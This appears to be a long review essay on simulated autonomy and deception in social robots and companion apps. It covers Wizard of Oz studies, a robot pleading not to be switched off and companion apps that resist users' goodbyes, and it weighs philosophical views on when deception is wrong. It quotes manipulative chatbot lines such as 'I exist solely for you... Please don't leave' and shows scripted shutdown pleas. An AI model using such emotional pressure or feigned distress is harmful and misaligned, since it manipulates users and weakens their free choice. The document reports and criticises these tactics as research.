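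An older experiment in the same chapter resembles the situation with a hidden operator. Participants who controlled an electromagnet that moved a set of marbles rarely described the marbles as having intentions. Those without control did so significantly more often. Similarly, an operator with a tablet knows why the robot turned its head, but the resident in front of it has to find an explanation, and an obvious one is that the robot has a mind.

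Waytz and Norton (2014) turned this research into design advice. They listed unpredictability alongside faces, voices, mimicry and empathy as features that could make people more comfortable with robots, and suggested that people would like some unpredictability in robots that do emotional work. If they are right, companies have a commercial reason to add a random timer to a companion robot, even if the robot has nothing to decide.

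A robot can also seem self-directed when its behaviour is predictable. In one experiment in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (2026), people watched short videos of two robots moving to a goal past some boxes. One robot always took the shorter path and the other always took the longer one. Viewers rated the efficient robot as better at learning and more sensitive to its surroundings, although the videos contained no evidence of learning. Competence, like irregular behaviour, can therefore suggest inner abilities, and a designer can script either.

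### A robot that cheats

Behaviour looks especially self-directed when it serves the machine's apparent interests. In *No Fair!!* (Short, Hart and colleagues, 2010), 60 people played rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico. In one version, the robot played fairly. In another, it sometimes announced that it had won a round it had lost. In a third, it changed its hand after seeing the other player's, turning a loss into a win.

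Players were more socially engaged with the cheating robots and attributed more mental states to them. They tended to see the false announcement as a malfunction and the changed hand as deliberate cheating. In their review of deceptive robots in games, Esposito and colleagues also report that people may judge deceptive actions as deliberate and deceptive speech as unintentional.

A wrong announcement can easily be put down to a malfunction, because speech recognition and scorekeeping often fail. It is hard to explain why a robot would change its hand at just the right moment without supposing that it wanted to win. The players were right that somebody had intended the change, but the intention belonged to the researchers, who had decided beforehand that the robot would cheat.

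### Human timing

*Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes early experiments on whether people can recognise human timing in a robot. Participants sat opposite a robot that pointed or looked at something on a screen. The robot moved either after a fixed delay or with the timing of a person's key presses, and participants had to decide which.

A fixed delay is easy to recognise as programmed, so a team at the Italian Institute of Technology tried a less regular program. Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, had pairs of people perform a joint Simon task. In a Simon task, players press a button according to a feature of what appears on a screen, such as its colour, and ignore where it appears. In the joint version, two partners share the task. Each participant's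 partner was an iCub robot beside them. Sometimes the other member of the pair, sitting in another room, controlled the robot's button presses, and sometimes a program did. Ciardo explains in IO+'s *Response time variability in robots can be perceived as human-like* that the team made the program by slightly varying the average human response.

Participants recognised when a person was in control more often than they would have by guessing, but they couldn't tell when the program was. Ciardo and colleagues point out that the program's response times stayed within the human range but were not distributed the way a person's are. So a rough imitation of human variability was enough to keep people from recognising the program.

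The task involved only pressing buttons, and participants judged whether a human or a program was in control. Someone can answer "human" without thinking that the robot itself has a mind, but the two ideas seem to be linked. In the first study of *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, participants expected more varied behaviour from a human than from a Nao, a bear-like robot or a laptop, and they closely associated varied behaviour with having inner states. The timer in the robot that looks up at random may therefore not have to copy the precise pattern of human glances.

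### Robovie and the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues studied how children react when a robot objects to its treatment (*"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"*, 2012). Ninety children, aged 9, 12 and 15, each spent about 15 minutes talking and playing with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The robot seemed to operate by itself, but people controlled it from another room, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study.

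Towards the end, during Robovie's turn in a guessing game, a second experimenter came in and said the robot had to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was only a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that it did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. On the way to the closet, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark and asked not to go in. The experimenter put it in anyway. An interviewer then questioned each child for most of an hour.

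Of the 90 children, 79% thought Robovie was intelligent, 60% thought it had feelings, and 77% thought it could be their friend. 54% said it had been wrong to put it in the closet. But most thought people could buy and sell it, and most did not think it should have the vote. The 15-year-olds attributed less to Robovie than the younger children did, although more than half still saw it as a social being with a mind.

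Every child saw the protest, so the study can't show how much it contributed. Fifteen minutes of friendly conversation with what was really an adult might have been enough by itself. It is also unclear what the children meant by "feelings". They had just heard the robot say, in a convincing voice and at the right moment, that its feelings were hurt, and given what they knew, it was not unreasonable to believe it.

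### A plea not to be switched off

Horstmann and colleagues included a comparison group. Their 85 participants, nearly all students and about 23 years old on average, believed they were helping to test a new algorithm. An experimenter in a separate room chose the Nao robot's scripted responses. To explain her absence, the team told participants that she had to check a data transfer on the floor above and wouldn't hear or see anything.

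Each participant worked with the robot for about ten minutes, planning a week and answering its questions. A voice from the loudspeakers then said that the data was being saved and that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot stayed silent for about half of the participants, but for the others it cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

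Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. The style of the earlier conversation, social or functional, had no significant effect on this choice. The 14 people who left the robot on explained why in their own words. Eight felt sorry for it, six didn't want to act against its will, three pointed out that they had been free to choose, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

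Among the people who switched the robot off, those who had heard its plea took 10 seconds on average to reach for the button, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who had not. People who heard the plea after the functional conversation, in which the robot had said nothing personal, took longest, at about 14 seconds. Their times varied so widely that a few very slow participants may account for much of that average. People who heard the plea after the social conversation took about 6 seconds.

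Horstmann and colleagues conclude that participants took the objection as a sign of autonomy. This is plausible, and six participants mentioned the robot's will, which supports it. But although participants rated how likeable, alive and intelligent the robot seemed, the paper uses only the likeability ratings, so it has no direct measure of whether the plea made the robot seem more autonomous. The experiment also had no version in which the robot gave a practical reason to stay on, such as an unfinished update. Some people might have complied with that just as readily.

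The result is easy to overstate, since seven out of ten people who heard the robot beg still switched it off, most of them within a few seconds. But one sentence written in advance raised the share who left it on from about 2% to 30%, in a group made up largely of students on technical courses.

### Companion apps that object to goodbye

The protest in those two experiments was a research tool, but companion apps produce similar lines for paying customers. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell from a prepared list and recorded the reply, 200 times for each app. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but the user's side was simulated and only the replies came from the apps.

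Five of the apps answered with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases. PolyBuzz did so in 59%, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did, so a companion app doesn't have to behave this way. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion physically holding the user back.

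The team then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion based on GPT-4, and then sent a farewell as instructed. The reply was either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the apps. After the polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. All five manipulative lines kept people longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 further messages. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they stayed for 42 seconds.

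The successful line makes Jessie seem to have just thought of something, although the researchers had scripted it and everyone in that group received it. People stayed because they were curious. Some of the other lines drew extra messages by making people angry, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect of any of them.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three quarters, the person had repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they had been polite about it. One participant told the chatbot to take care of itself. So people spent much of the added time trying to leave without being rude to the chatbot. They could have done this without believing that it had feelings.

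In another experiment, people who only read such an exchange disliked the needy and coercive lines and said they would be more likely to stop using the app. They rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral reply but reacted to it no more negatively. A company that wants to keep users talking without annoying them would probably choose that line.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies in the real apps come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards long conversations, or from some side effect of training. If a model composed "please don't leave" by itself, it chose the words autonomously, but the claim to need the user would be no more accurate than if a developer had scripted it.

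### From ten minutes to several months

Researchers in these experiments randomly assigned people to hear a plea or not, or to receive a polite goodbye or a manipulative one, so the results can show that a scripted line changes what people do at a first meeting. They also suggest that the effect doesn't depend on a long relationship. When De Freitas's team repeated the "one more thing" test with 1,160 people, the line worked as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

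Neither conversation is much like living with a companion for a year, and the effects could fade over that time. Esposito and colleagues report that a robot's obviously misleading movements fool people at first but lose their effect as people get used to them, whereas subtler or changing movements keep people uncertain. Horstmann's hesitation times also suggest that the effects could fade. People who had already heard about the giant pizza and the birthday needed less than half as long to switch off a pleading robot as people who had heard nothing personal from it. Someone whose doll has said "I waited for you all day" every evening for months may hardly notice it any more.

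The effects could also grow over time. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to have little effect in their experiment because it usually depends on an established relationship. A line like "I need you" might work much better on someone who has confided in the same companion for months. They mention that Replika users reported something like grief when the company removed the app's erotic role-play. This is good evidence that long-term users become attached, but it doesn't show whether scripted initiative contributed. Those users had also chosen the app, and they may have been lonelier or more open to such a relationship than people on a paid survey panel.

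Berzuk and colleagues warn that studies of persuasive robots are often scripted and staged to produce an unusually strong effect, with behaviour that no real product could manage. They add that simple behaviour in realistic settings is increasingly proving effective as well. The warning applies to Robovie's argument with the experimenter, since a hidden person could time each objection, but not to the companion apps, which are already on sale.

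A company with a companion app could learn much more by switching off unprompted messages for a random half of its new users. After six months, it could compare how much the two groups used the app, how lonely they were, and whether they believed the app had been thinking about them.

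## Whether simulated autonomy is deception, and when it is wrong

When a companion doll tells its owner that it waited for her all day, it says something false, but that alone doesn't show that its makers have deceived or wronged her. An actor playing Hamlet also says something false when he says he is the Prince of Denmark, and he neither deceives nor wrongs his audience.

Philosophers writing about robot deception have mostly asked whether a robot may act fond of someone when it feels nothing. Their arguments apply only partly to autonomy, because it may be impossible to find out whether a machine feels anything, but there is usually a record of who or what produced a particular remark.

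### Danaher's three types

In 2020 the philosopher John Danaher proposed a scheme for analyzing robot deception that later experiments have used. By his definition, a robot deceives when it gives a signal, such as a sentence or a glance, that violates what people normally expect from such signals, and this serves an ulterior purpose. That purpose may be the manufacturer's, so the robot doesn't need intentions of its own.

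Danaher distinguishes three types of robot deception by what the deception is about. External state deception misrepresents something outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have. The usual example is a robot that turns its eyes away, as a tactful person would, while a camera elsewhere in its body keeps recording.

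Danaher thinks lies about the outside world are no more puzzling from a robot than from a person. He takes a less usual view of simulated feelings, arguing that simulating a feeling is, in most cases, not deception. This is his reply to critics who object that simulated love is never love, such as Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology.

Danaher calls the theory behind this ethical behaviourism. A woman can judge her partner's love only by his words and conduct, and if these are consistent, she is entitled to believe he loves her. Danaher argues that the same kind of evidence should count for a robot, and that facts about biology or brains don't override it. He points to people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave largely like anyone else, and whose feelings nobody dismisses. The theory concerns what people are justified in believing and leaves open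 what feelings are.

The theory does require the behaviour to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see. If its gaze follows someone around the room and it can describe their clothes, the evidence is much better. A robot that professes affection and then acts against its owner's interests may be a false friend, but for Danaher the fault is its inconsistent conduct, not its lack of inner feelings.

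Danaher considers concealment much more serious, because it can amount to betrayal. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, which rest on a shared history and carry duties of loyalty. Companies sell companion robots to fill the role of a friend. If such a robot secretly records its owner for someone else, it undermines the relationship much as a disloyal friend would. Danaher admits the irony that anyone who dismisses all robot friendship as fake can't explain the harm this way, because only a relationship that was real in some sense can be betrayed.

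A hidden camera in a companion robot is worse than one in a car park, whether or not the friendship is real, because people say and do more in front of a companion.

### Where a hidden operator fits

A hidden operator involves more than one of Danaher's types of deception. The robot seems to understand speech and choose its replies, which it can't do, so there is superficial state deception. It also conceals its ability to send everything it sees and hears to a person in another room, which is hidden state deception. If a child asks whether anyone else is listening and the robot says no, the operator has also lied about the outside world.

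The scheme is still useful here because it separates two complaints that are easy to confuse. A nursing-home resident in this position overestimates the robot, and she also doesn't know that another person is involved. Telling her only that the robot is less clever than it looks would correct the first mistake but not the second, which is more serious.

Danaher's lenient view of simulation doesn't help the operator much. A robot controlled by a skilled person behaves more completely and consistently than almost any program, so by the behavioural test the resident may conclude that someone understands her. She would be right, but that someone is the operator. For such cases, Danaher asks whose motives the robot's signals really serve. The question is named after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes love letters on behalf of a handsomer man and the woman who receives them falls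 in love with someone who doesn't exist. A Wizard of Oz operator is in a similar position to Cyrano, and the resident is as badly placed as the woman in the play to ask whose motives are being served.

The argument also doesn't carry over for a more basic reason. Ethical behaviourism is persuasive because minds are private, but autonomy, meaning who or what selected the behaviour, isn't private. Nobody can open the robot and check whether it wanted to visit, but anyone with the software logs can check whether an operator picked the room. The statement "I felt like visiting" therefore contains two claims, one about a feeling and one about how the visit came about. Danaher's argument may protect the claim about the feeling, but the claim about how the visit came about is simply true or false.

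### Judging from the side of the deceived

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey focus on the person who is deceived, and argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to. They judge such deception by its harm to individuals and society. People may overestimate what a robot can do or imagine that it is sentient, and then trust it too much or leave it to look after children and frail older people. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues write that the Sharkeys consider deception by a robot never acceptable, but judging deception by its harm leaves room for harmless deception.

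This approach is attractive because designers seldom think of themselves as deceivers. Someone who programs a robot to look up at random intervals may only want it to seem less stiff. Carli, in *Social robotics and deception*, gives a reason not to accept that excuse too quickly. The paper distinguishes people's own tendency to see human traits in machines from a developer's deliberate choice to add features that encourage it. A developer who makes that choice has the expertise to foresee the effect, even without wishing to mislead anyone.

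One objection to this account is that it is very broad. If a false belief is enough for deception, an owner who decides that a plain vacuum cleaner has a temper has been deceived by it. The Sharkeys can reply that only harmful deception is wrong, but then wrongness depends almost entirely on harm, which fits some important cases badly. Suppose a child in hospital tells a robot something she wouldn't tell her mother, unaware that a person is operating it. The operator is kind and tells nobody, and the child feels better and never finds out. It is hard to identify any harm, yet she chose whom to confide in based on false information.

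One could plausibly answer that losing control over a secret is itself a harm, but then harm has to include being misled about something that matters to the person, whatever the consequences. The Sharkeys' emphasis on the person deceived is still a good corrective, because a resident's mistake is the same whether or not a designer planned it. Intention and foresight matter more when deciding whom to blame.

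### Appropriate responses instead of authentic ones

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh (2011) distinguishes three meanings the accusation of deception could have: that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, or that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not.

Coeckelbergh answers the charge of intentional deception by arguing that robots can't intend anything without consciousness, and that designers usually want people to communicate easily with the robot. He adds that nobody objects to showing young children films in which bears and rabbits talk. He answers the objection that a robot's emotions are unreal by arguing that people already respond to invented characters in films and games, and that the idea that a feeling must express a true inner self is fairly recent and Romantic.

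The charge of pretence draws on Robert and Linda Sparrow, who argued in 2006 that people have a duty to see the world as it is. Coeckelbergh answers that a robot may appear as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and that it isn't obvious why one appearance should take priority. He also turns the charge of paternalism on the critics, since a philosopher who tells a contented owner that her experience is an illusion is overruling her too.

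He suggests replacing authenticity with the requirement that emotional responses be appropriate to the social context. People and robots would have to learn what is appropriate. This is convincing for small acts of comfort. A nurse who acts cheerful with patients while having a bad day isn't lying to them in any serious sense. Similarly, a robot that says "that must have hurt" after an injection has responded suitably, whether or not it feels anything.

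With a hidden operator, however, the patient doesn't know the context. A tender question at bedtime might be appropriate from a program but inappropriate from a night-shift technician the patient has never met. Neither patient nor technician can work out what is suitable if the patient doesn't know the technician is there. The argument about appearances doesn't help either, because the technician is another person, whereas "machine" and "companion" may be two ways of seeing the same robot. The charge of paternalism also applies to the people who run the robot if they have decided that the patient is happier not knowing.

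Coeckelbergh's practical advice is more cautious than his theory. He recommends that, for now, designers who want people to trust their robots build ones that don't provoke accusations of deception. He also agrees with the Sparrows that using robots to reduce human contact in elderly care is a moral problem.

### The defence of make-believe

People talk to puppets, worry about them and laugh at their jokes while knowing they are only puppets. The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer argued in 2023 that people treat social robots in much the same way, as depictions of social agents. On this view, a girl who pleads on a robot's behalf may be taking part in a story, and the robot's remarks deceive her no more than a play does.

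Carli considers a version of this defence based on magic shows. Spectators are amused and not horrified because they know the magician hasn't cut anyone in half, and robot users might likewise know that the affection is simulated. Carli replies that pretending differs from believing. A child imagines that an ordinary toy is alive, but a social robot is designed to move and speak, so it gives its signals whether or not anyone has decided to play.

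*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* (2020) describes "partial deception", in which people know they are dealing with a machine but still begin to care for it or hesitate to hurt it. The paper argues that this suspension of disbelief is not always willing, because people often don't notice how the machine affects them.

That is a good point about influence, but calling such influence deception stretches the word. People flinch at horror films without believing they are in danger. A companion app that keeps someone talking by appealing to their good manners may not give them any false beliefs, so the better complaint is that the company manipulates them.

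The make-believe defence has a more serious weakness when applied to autonomy. Spectators at a puppet theatre know that there is a puppeteer, even if a curtain hides her. The resident in the nursing home may willingly play along with the robot's moods while believing that software produces them. She isn't pretending that there is no operator, because she has never thought about one. Willing make-believe can therefore excuse a good deal of simulated feeling, but it excuses simulated autonomy only if the audience knows that something or someone else may be in control.

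Some people can't tell the pretence from the facts, even after an explanation. A person with advanced dementia, for example, may forget the explanation by the next visit.

### The defence of beneficial deception

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the AI researcher Will Bridewell argued in 2017 that robots will sometimes need to deceive. In their account, deception breaks a standing norm, usually honesty, which a more important norm can override. Someone might praise a depressed friend's haircut because supporting the friend matters more than giving an accurate opinion.

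Melo Cruz and colleagues mention a rehabilitation system that displayed less effort than patients were making during their exercises. The patients responded by trying harder, and their rehabilitation went better, so the deception helped the patients themselves.

Faked autonomy is seldom necessary in that way. A robot could tell the resident, "The nurses thought you might like some company." She would probably enjoy the visit just as much, perhaps more, because a person had thought of her. The defence is stronger when the truth would distress someone who can't make use of it. Even then, a care home that saves money on staff has a motive to see its own deceptions as kind, so someone else should check its judgement that residents benefit.

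### What people say about three deceptive robots

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people online to judge Danaher's three types of robot deception. Each person read one short story.

In the story about an external lie, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her household robot when her husband will be home. The robot tells her he will be home soon, although he died about three years ago. In the story about a hidden capacity, a guest called Alex rents a house where a robot housekeeper secretly films while it cleans. In the story about a simulated state, a robot in a home goods shop helps a worker called Anita carry a couch and complains, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow". Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks a colleague to help instead.

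| Story | Readers who called the robot deceptive | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Average approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria (external state) | 55% | 62.4 | 22.7 |
| Secret filming (hidden state) | 73% | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Complaint of soreness (superficial state) | 55% | 60.4 | −39.3 |

Readers found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the complaint of soreness, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint, so they evidently didn't take "deceptive" to mean "wrong". The team had expected more people to be unsure about the complaint, because philosophers disagree about such cases, but between 20% and 23% were unsure in every story.

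Readers also had to say how they would justify the robot's behaviour. Of the 169 people who read about Maria, 98 said that the lie prevented harm or spared her feelings, and only ten called it unjustifiable. For the filming, 38 cited security or checking the cleaning, while 58 said that nothing justified it. The complaint of soreness divided people more evenly. Forty-four thought the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues, 38 found no justification, and 46 pointed to its programming or said that a robot can't deceive.

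The complaint of soreness comes closest to faked autonomy because, like "I felt like visiting," it implies an inner life that the robot lacks. But who chose the words is never at issue in the story, and the robot seems to produce them by itself. The complaint also makes extra work for another worker, which may explain much of the disapproval. The story about filming shares a different feature with the hidden-operator case, a concealed observer. Neither story has a person passing off their own decisions as the robot's.

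This makes the ranking a weak test of Danaher's claim that concealment is worst. Secretly filming a guest would be outrageous even with an ordinary camera and no robot. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one story for each type and that the stories differed in other ways. They also suggest that videos or real encounters would be a better test than text. Readers also knew all the facts from the start, whereas a real resident would have to discover them.

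The answers about blame are more informative. When asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, 111 readers of the filming story named the owner or manager of the house, and 16 named the programmer or creator. The paper's abstract attributes this deception to the designers, but readers mainly named the owner or manager. In each of the other stories, about three quarters of readers named nobody but the robot, although somebody must have built or programmed it to talk that way.

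Rosero and colleagues connect this with a study by Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast. In it, students who received harsh feedback while preparing for an exam assigned less blame when they thought the feedback came from a pre-programmed agent than when they thought a person was responding live through an avatar. An operator who passes as a robot may therefore go unnoticed and also escape some of the blame. This gives organisations an additional, though bad, reason to prefer faked autonomy.

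### Risk and the age of the person deceived

Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, including the roboticists Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin, studied well-meant deception in three surveys of Americans in early 2023. The first survey, of 86 people, described a human deceiver. The second, of 82, described a robot instead, and the third, of 78, added videos of the robot for most scenarios.

Two situations carried a high risk. In one, an instructor gives an older adult false encouragement about how well they are sorting their pills. In the other, a swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, without intending to. The low-risk situation was a game of Connect 4 in which the opponent secretly plays badly or lets the learner cheat.

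When the deceiver was a robot and people read only text, 86% of answers opposed deception about the pills and 82% opposed it at the pool. But in the board game, 60% accepted deceiving an older adult and 51% accepted deceiving a child. In their explanations, people feared a fatal mistake with the pills, while many said that nothing serious depended on a game.

Melo Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge deception by robots and by humans similarly, but their figures only partly support this. Acceptance of deceiving a child in the game was 71% with a human opponent and 51% with a robot. They also pooled several answers from each person. For the pills, 86 people gave 613 answers, and treating these as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Pooling is unlikely to have caused the large gap between the pills and the game, but as the team points out, the two scenarios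 differ in more than risk.

The finding about age is less certain. In the high-risk situations where the learner was calm and doing well, more people would deceive the child than the older adult. In the text survey about robots, 29% accepted deceiving only the child and 6% accepted deceiving only the older adult. But the child was learning to swim and the adult was sorting medicine, so the task may explain the difference. In Connect 4, where both had the same task, age made no clear difference in seven of nine comparisons, and the other two showed differences in opposite directions.

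Age did affect people's reasons. Some said that letting an older player win was insulting and patronising, while those who objected to letting a child win more often said that children have to learn to lose. A robot that feigns spontaneous affection for an older person could offend in the same way, although the surveys didn't ask about this. The deceptions they did ask about all concerned the person's performance or safety, not who was controlling the robot.

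### Four weeks with an emotive robot

Surveys show what people disapprove of, but not whether the harms they fear occur. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tried to find out by taking a Pepper robot to two retirement villages. Fourteen people aged 61 to 90 completed the study. Each had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which Pepper taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds.

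The emotive version of the robot spoke faster and at a higher pitch when the topic was happy, lifted its head and made larger arm movements. For sad topics it did the opposite. Ten participants had four sessions with this version and four with a neutral one, in varying order. The other four participants had sessions only with the neutral version.

Most of the feared effects didn't appear. The ten participants didn't rate the robot significantly differently after the emotive sessions than after the neutral ones. Attachment was mostly low to medium and didn't grow over the month. But the group that had met both versions saw Pepper as more of a social being than the control group did, and agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". These are two positive results among many comparisons, and the control group had only four people.

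Two participants became highly attached, and already were at the first measurement, halfway through the sessions. Both had met the emotive robot. At the end, Van Maris and colleagues explained emotional deception to everyone and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three of the 14 said yes but found this acceptable, because they felt the robot would otherwise have been too machinelike and unpleasant to talk to. The two highly attached participants were among these three.

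The people with the most experience of being fond of the robot may have been best placed to say that it did them no harm, or their attachment may have made them forgiving, as a critic would fear. Fourteen people are too few to decide between these readings, or to rule out harm that affects one person in twenty.

The team also deliberately kept the emotional display in the study mild. The conversations were lessons rather than personal talks, and 13 participants had partners and said they weren't lonely. A lonely person who talks to a companion every evening may respond quite differently.

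An experimenter was also controlling Pepper by the Wizard of Oz method, prompting each step of the pre-programmed dialogue so that the robot continued at the right moment. In one village, the experimenter sat behind the participants, out of sight. So a study of whether feigned emotion deceives people also involved some feigned autonomy, but the closing interview asked only about the emotion. The three participants who found the deception acceptable were giving their opinion of the expressive voice and gestures, not of the experimenter's control.

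### What separates acceptable simulation from wrongful deception

Much depends on whether the audience knows that they are watching a performance and which parts of it are simulated. People at a puppet show know this. Adults who volunteer for an experiment know it partly, and preschool children don't know it at all. The audience has to know the relevant fact, so a sign that says "robot" isn't enough when a hidden person is operating the robot.

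If people don't know that the autonomy may be simulated, it matters what they do because of the false belief. An investor who buys shares after a staged demonstration relies on that belief much more than a resident who smiles at a scripted greeting, and so does a family that visits less often because the robot seems to seek out their mother's company. The survey answers about pills and board games fit this well, since people tolerated deception when little depended on it.

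Who benefits from a deception can be a warning sign, but it shouldn't by itself decide whether the deception is wrong. A deception that serves only the company is very hard to excuse. One that helps the deceived person may still be wrong if an honest alternative would have helped as much, or if the person would have refused the benefit knowing that it required deceiving them.

The remaining question is whether the person would object on learning the truth. It probably deserves the most weight, because it relies on the judgment of the person affected rather than a designer's good intentions or a philosopher's theory. It explains why a surprise party is acceptable but secretly listening to someone is not. It is hard to apply, because asking someone about a particular deception reveals it. A care home can instead ask residents on arrival what they would mind, and ask relatives about those who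 can no longer answer. It can also tell people afterwards and take their reactions seriously, though someone who has grown fond of the robot may forgive too easily.

The same words can be more or less wrong depending on these conditions. If a timer sends the robot into a resident's room and the robot says it felt like visiting, that is a small untruth of the kind people tell to be pleasant, as long as nothing depends on it. The untruth is more serious if she tells her daughter not to come because she believes the robot chooses to keep her company. If an operator typed the sentence and is watching through the camera while she gets dressed, she would almost certainly object, and kind wording would not make it acceptable.

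## What changes when people are told

Researchers can test disclosure by telling some people how a robot works, telling others nothing or something irrelevant, and comparing the two groups. They measure what people believe, such as whether a person was controlling the robot, and how people respond to it, including how close they feel to it and whether they trust it or take its advice. A disclosure can change the belief without changing the response. For example, a nursing-home resident might learn that an operator sent the robot to her room and still look forward to its next visit.

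### Children who knew about the operator

In 2016 Kory Westlund and Breazeal proposed telling young children about a robot's operator before or after they met the robot, to see whether this affected their trust and learning. Caroline van Straten's research group in Amsterdam later ran a similar test. In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 each met a Nao robot once. A person controlled the robot remotely, openly for some children and secretly for others. The researchers also varied whether the robot described itself, which gave four groups.

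Children who knew the robot was remote-controlled rated it as less autonomous and less humanlike. Knowing this didn't significantly change how alive the robot seemed, how much children felt they were in someone's company (social presence), how close they felt to it, or how much they trusted it. When the robot described itself, children saw it as less similar to themselves, but their closeness and trust didn't change.

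One excuse for hiding an operator is that the robot would otherwise lose its appeal, but these children went on liking it. In a University of Amsterdam (2021) announcement of her doctoral thesis, van Straten said that children might benefit from a relationship with a robot without adults "deceiving" them about what it can do.

Knowing about an operator could still have an effect on feelings that this experiment missed. If half of the 168 children were in each group, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect (a difference of 0.43 standard deviations), and it could easily have missed a smaller one.

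### Fourteen explanations in twelve minutes

*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) tested a disclosure about the robot's mind instead of its operator. In the study, 144 children aged 8 and 9 from six Dutch primary schools each spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot that chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced.

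An experimenter sat beside the children as they talked with the robot Nao, and interrupted 14 times. Nao's lines were the same for every child. With half of the children, the experimenter added something about the topic, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales. With the other half, she explained what the robot lacked. After Nao asked about a favourite colour, she said that "machines don't like or dislike anything". After it talked about people being happy when they win a match, she said that Nao was made of plastic and wires and didn't feel anything.

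Some of the explanations were demonstrations. When Nao asked a question that expected "fries" or "pancakes", the experimenter had the child answer "pizza", and the robot couldn't respond properly. Later she turned it to face the wrong way, and it carried on. At this point she was scripted to say, in English translation, that Nao "wanted to point to you", although she had already told the child that robots don't want anything.

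Another researcher then asked the children how far various statements applied, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the children rated | Average without the explanations | Average with them | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Nao is humanlike (first scale) | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
| Nao is humanlike (second scale) | 3.53 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Being with Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
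| Nao is similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% (not significant) |
| Trust in Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |

The two largest effects probably overstate how much the children's view of the robot changed. For the first scale, the children answered whether Nao could think for itself, could be happy and angry, and chose what it did. The experimenter had just told half of them that it couldn't do any of this, so they may have repeated her answers. Van Straten and colleagues recognised the problem and used the second scale as a check. But one of the questions on that scale was whether Nao was like a machine, and the experimenter had told those children that too.

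Answers to a more general question changed much less. The children placed Nao on a line from 1 (a human) to 9 (a machine). The average was 5.0, the midpoint, without the explanations and only 6.0 with them, even though the informed children had been reminded a dozen or so times that Nao was a machine.

The explanations also didn't mention that a research assistant in the same room was controlling Nao. The experimenter introduced her without saying what she was doing, and one explanation was that the computer inside Nao determined everything it did. Most children didn't notice the remote control. They had learned a good deal about the robot's lack of feelings but had been given misleading information about who controlled it.

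### Why trust fell in one study and not in the other

Children trusted Nao less when they learned that it had no mind, but not when they learned that it had an operator. The amount of information may be part of the reason, since the first disclosure involved 14 interruptions in 12 minutes, but the content probably matters too. The 2020 study measured trust by asking children whether Nao was honest, trustworthy and able to keep a secret. Children who accept that a robot has no thoughts or intentions have good reason to doubt that it can be honest. If they learn about an operator instead, they may think less of the robot's abilities, but they also know that a person is involved, and most children that age are used to trusting adults. Any link between that trust and their answers is speculative, because the ratings don't show whom they had in mind.

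Van Straten and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of trust. The children may have come to doubt that the robot was honest and meant well, or they may have felt that it had kept quiet about its limits and left the experimenter to reveal them. In a later experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, reported in *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told some of the children that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children trusted it less than the others did even though it hadn't hidden its limits, so the feeling that the robot had withheld something can't be the whole explanation.

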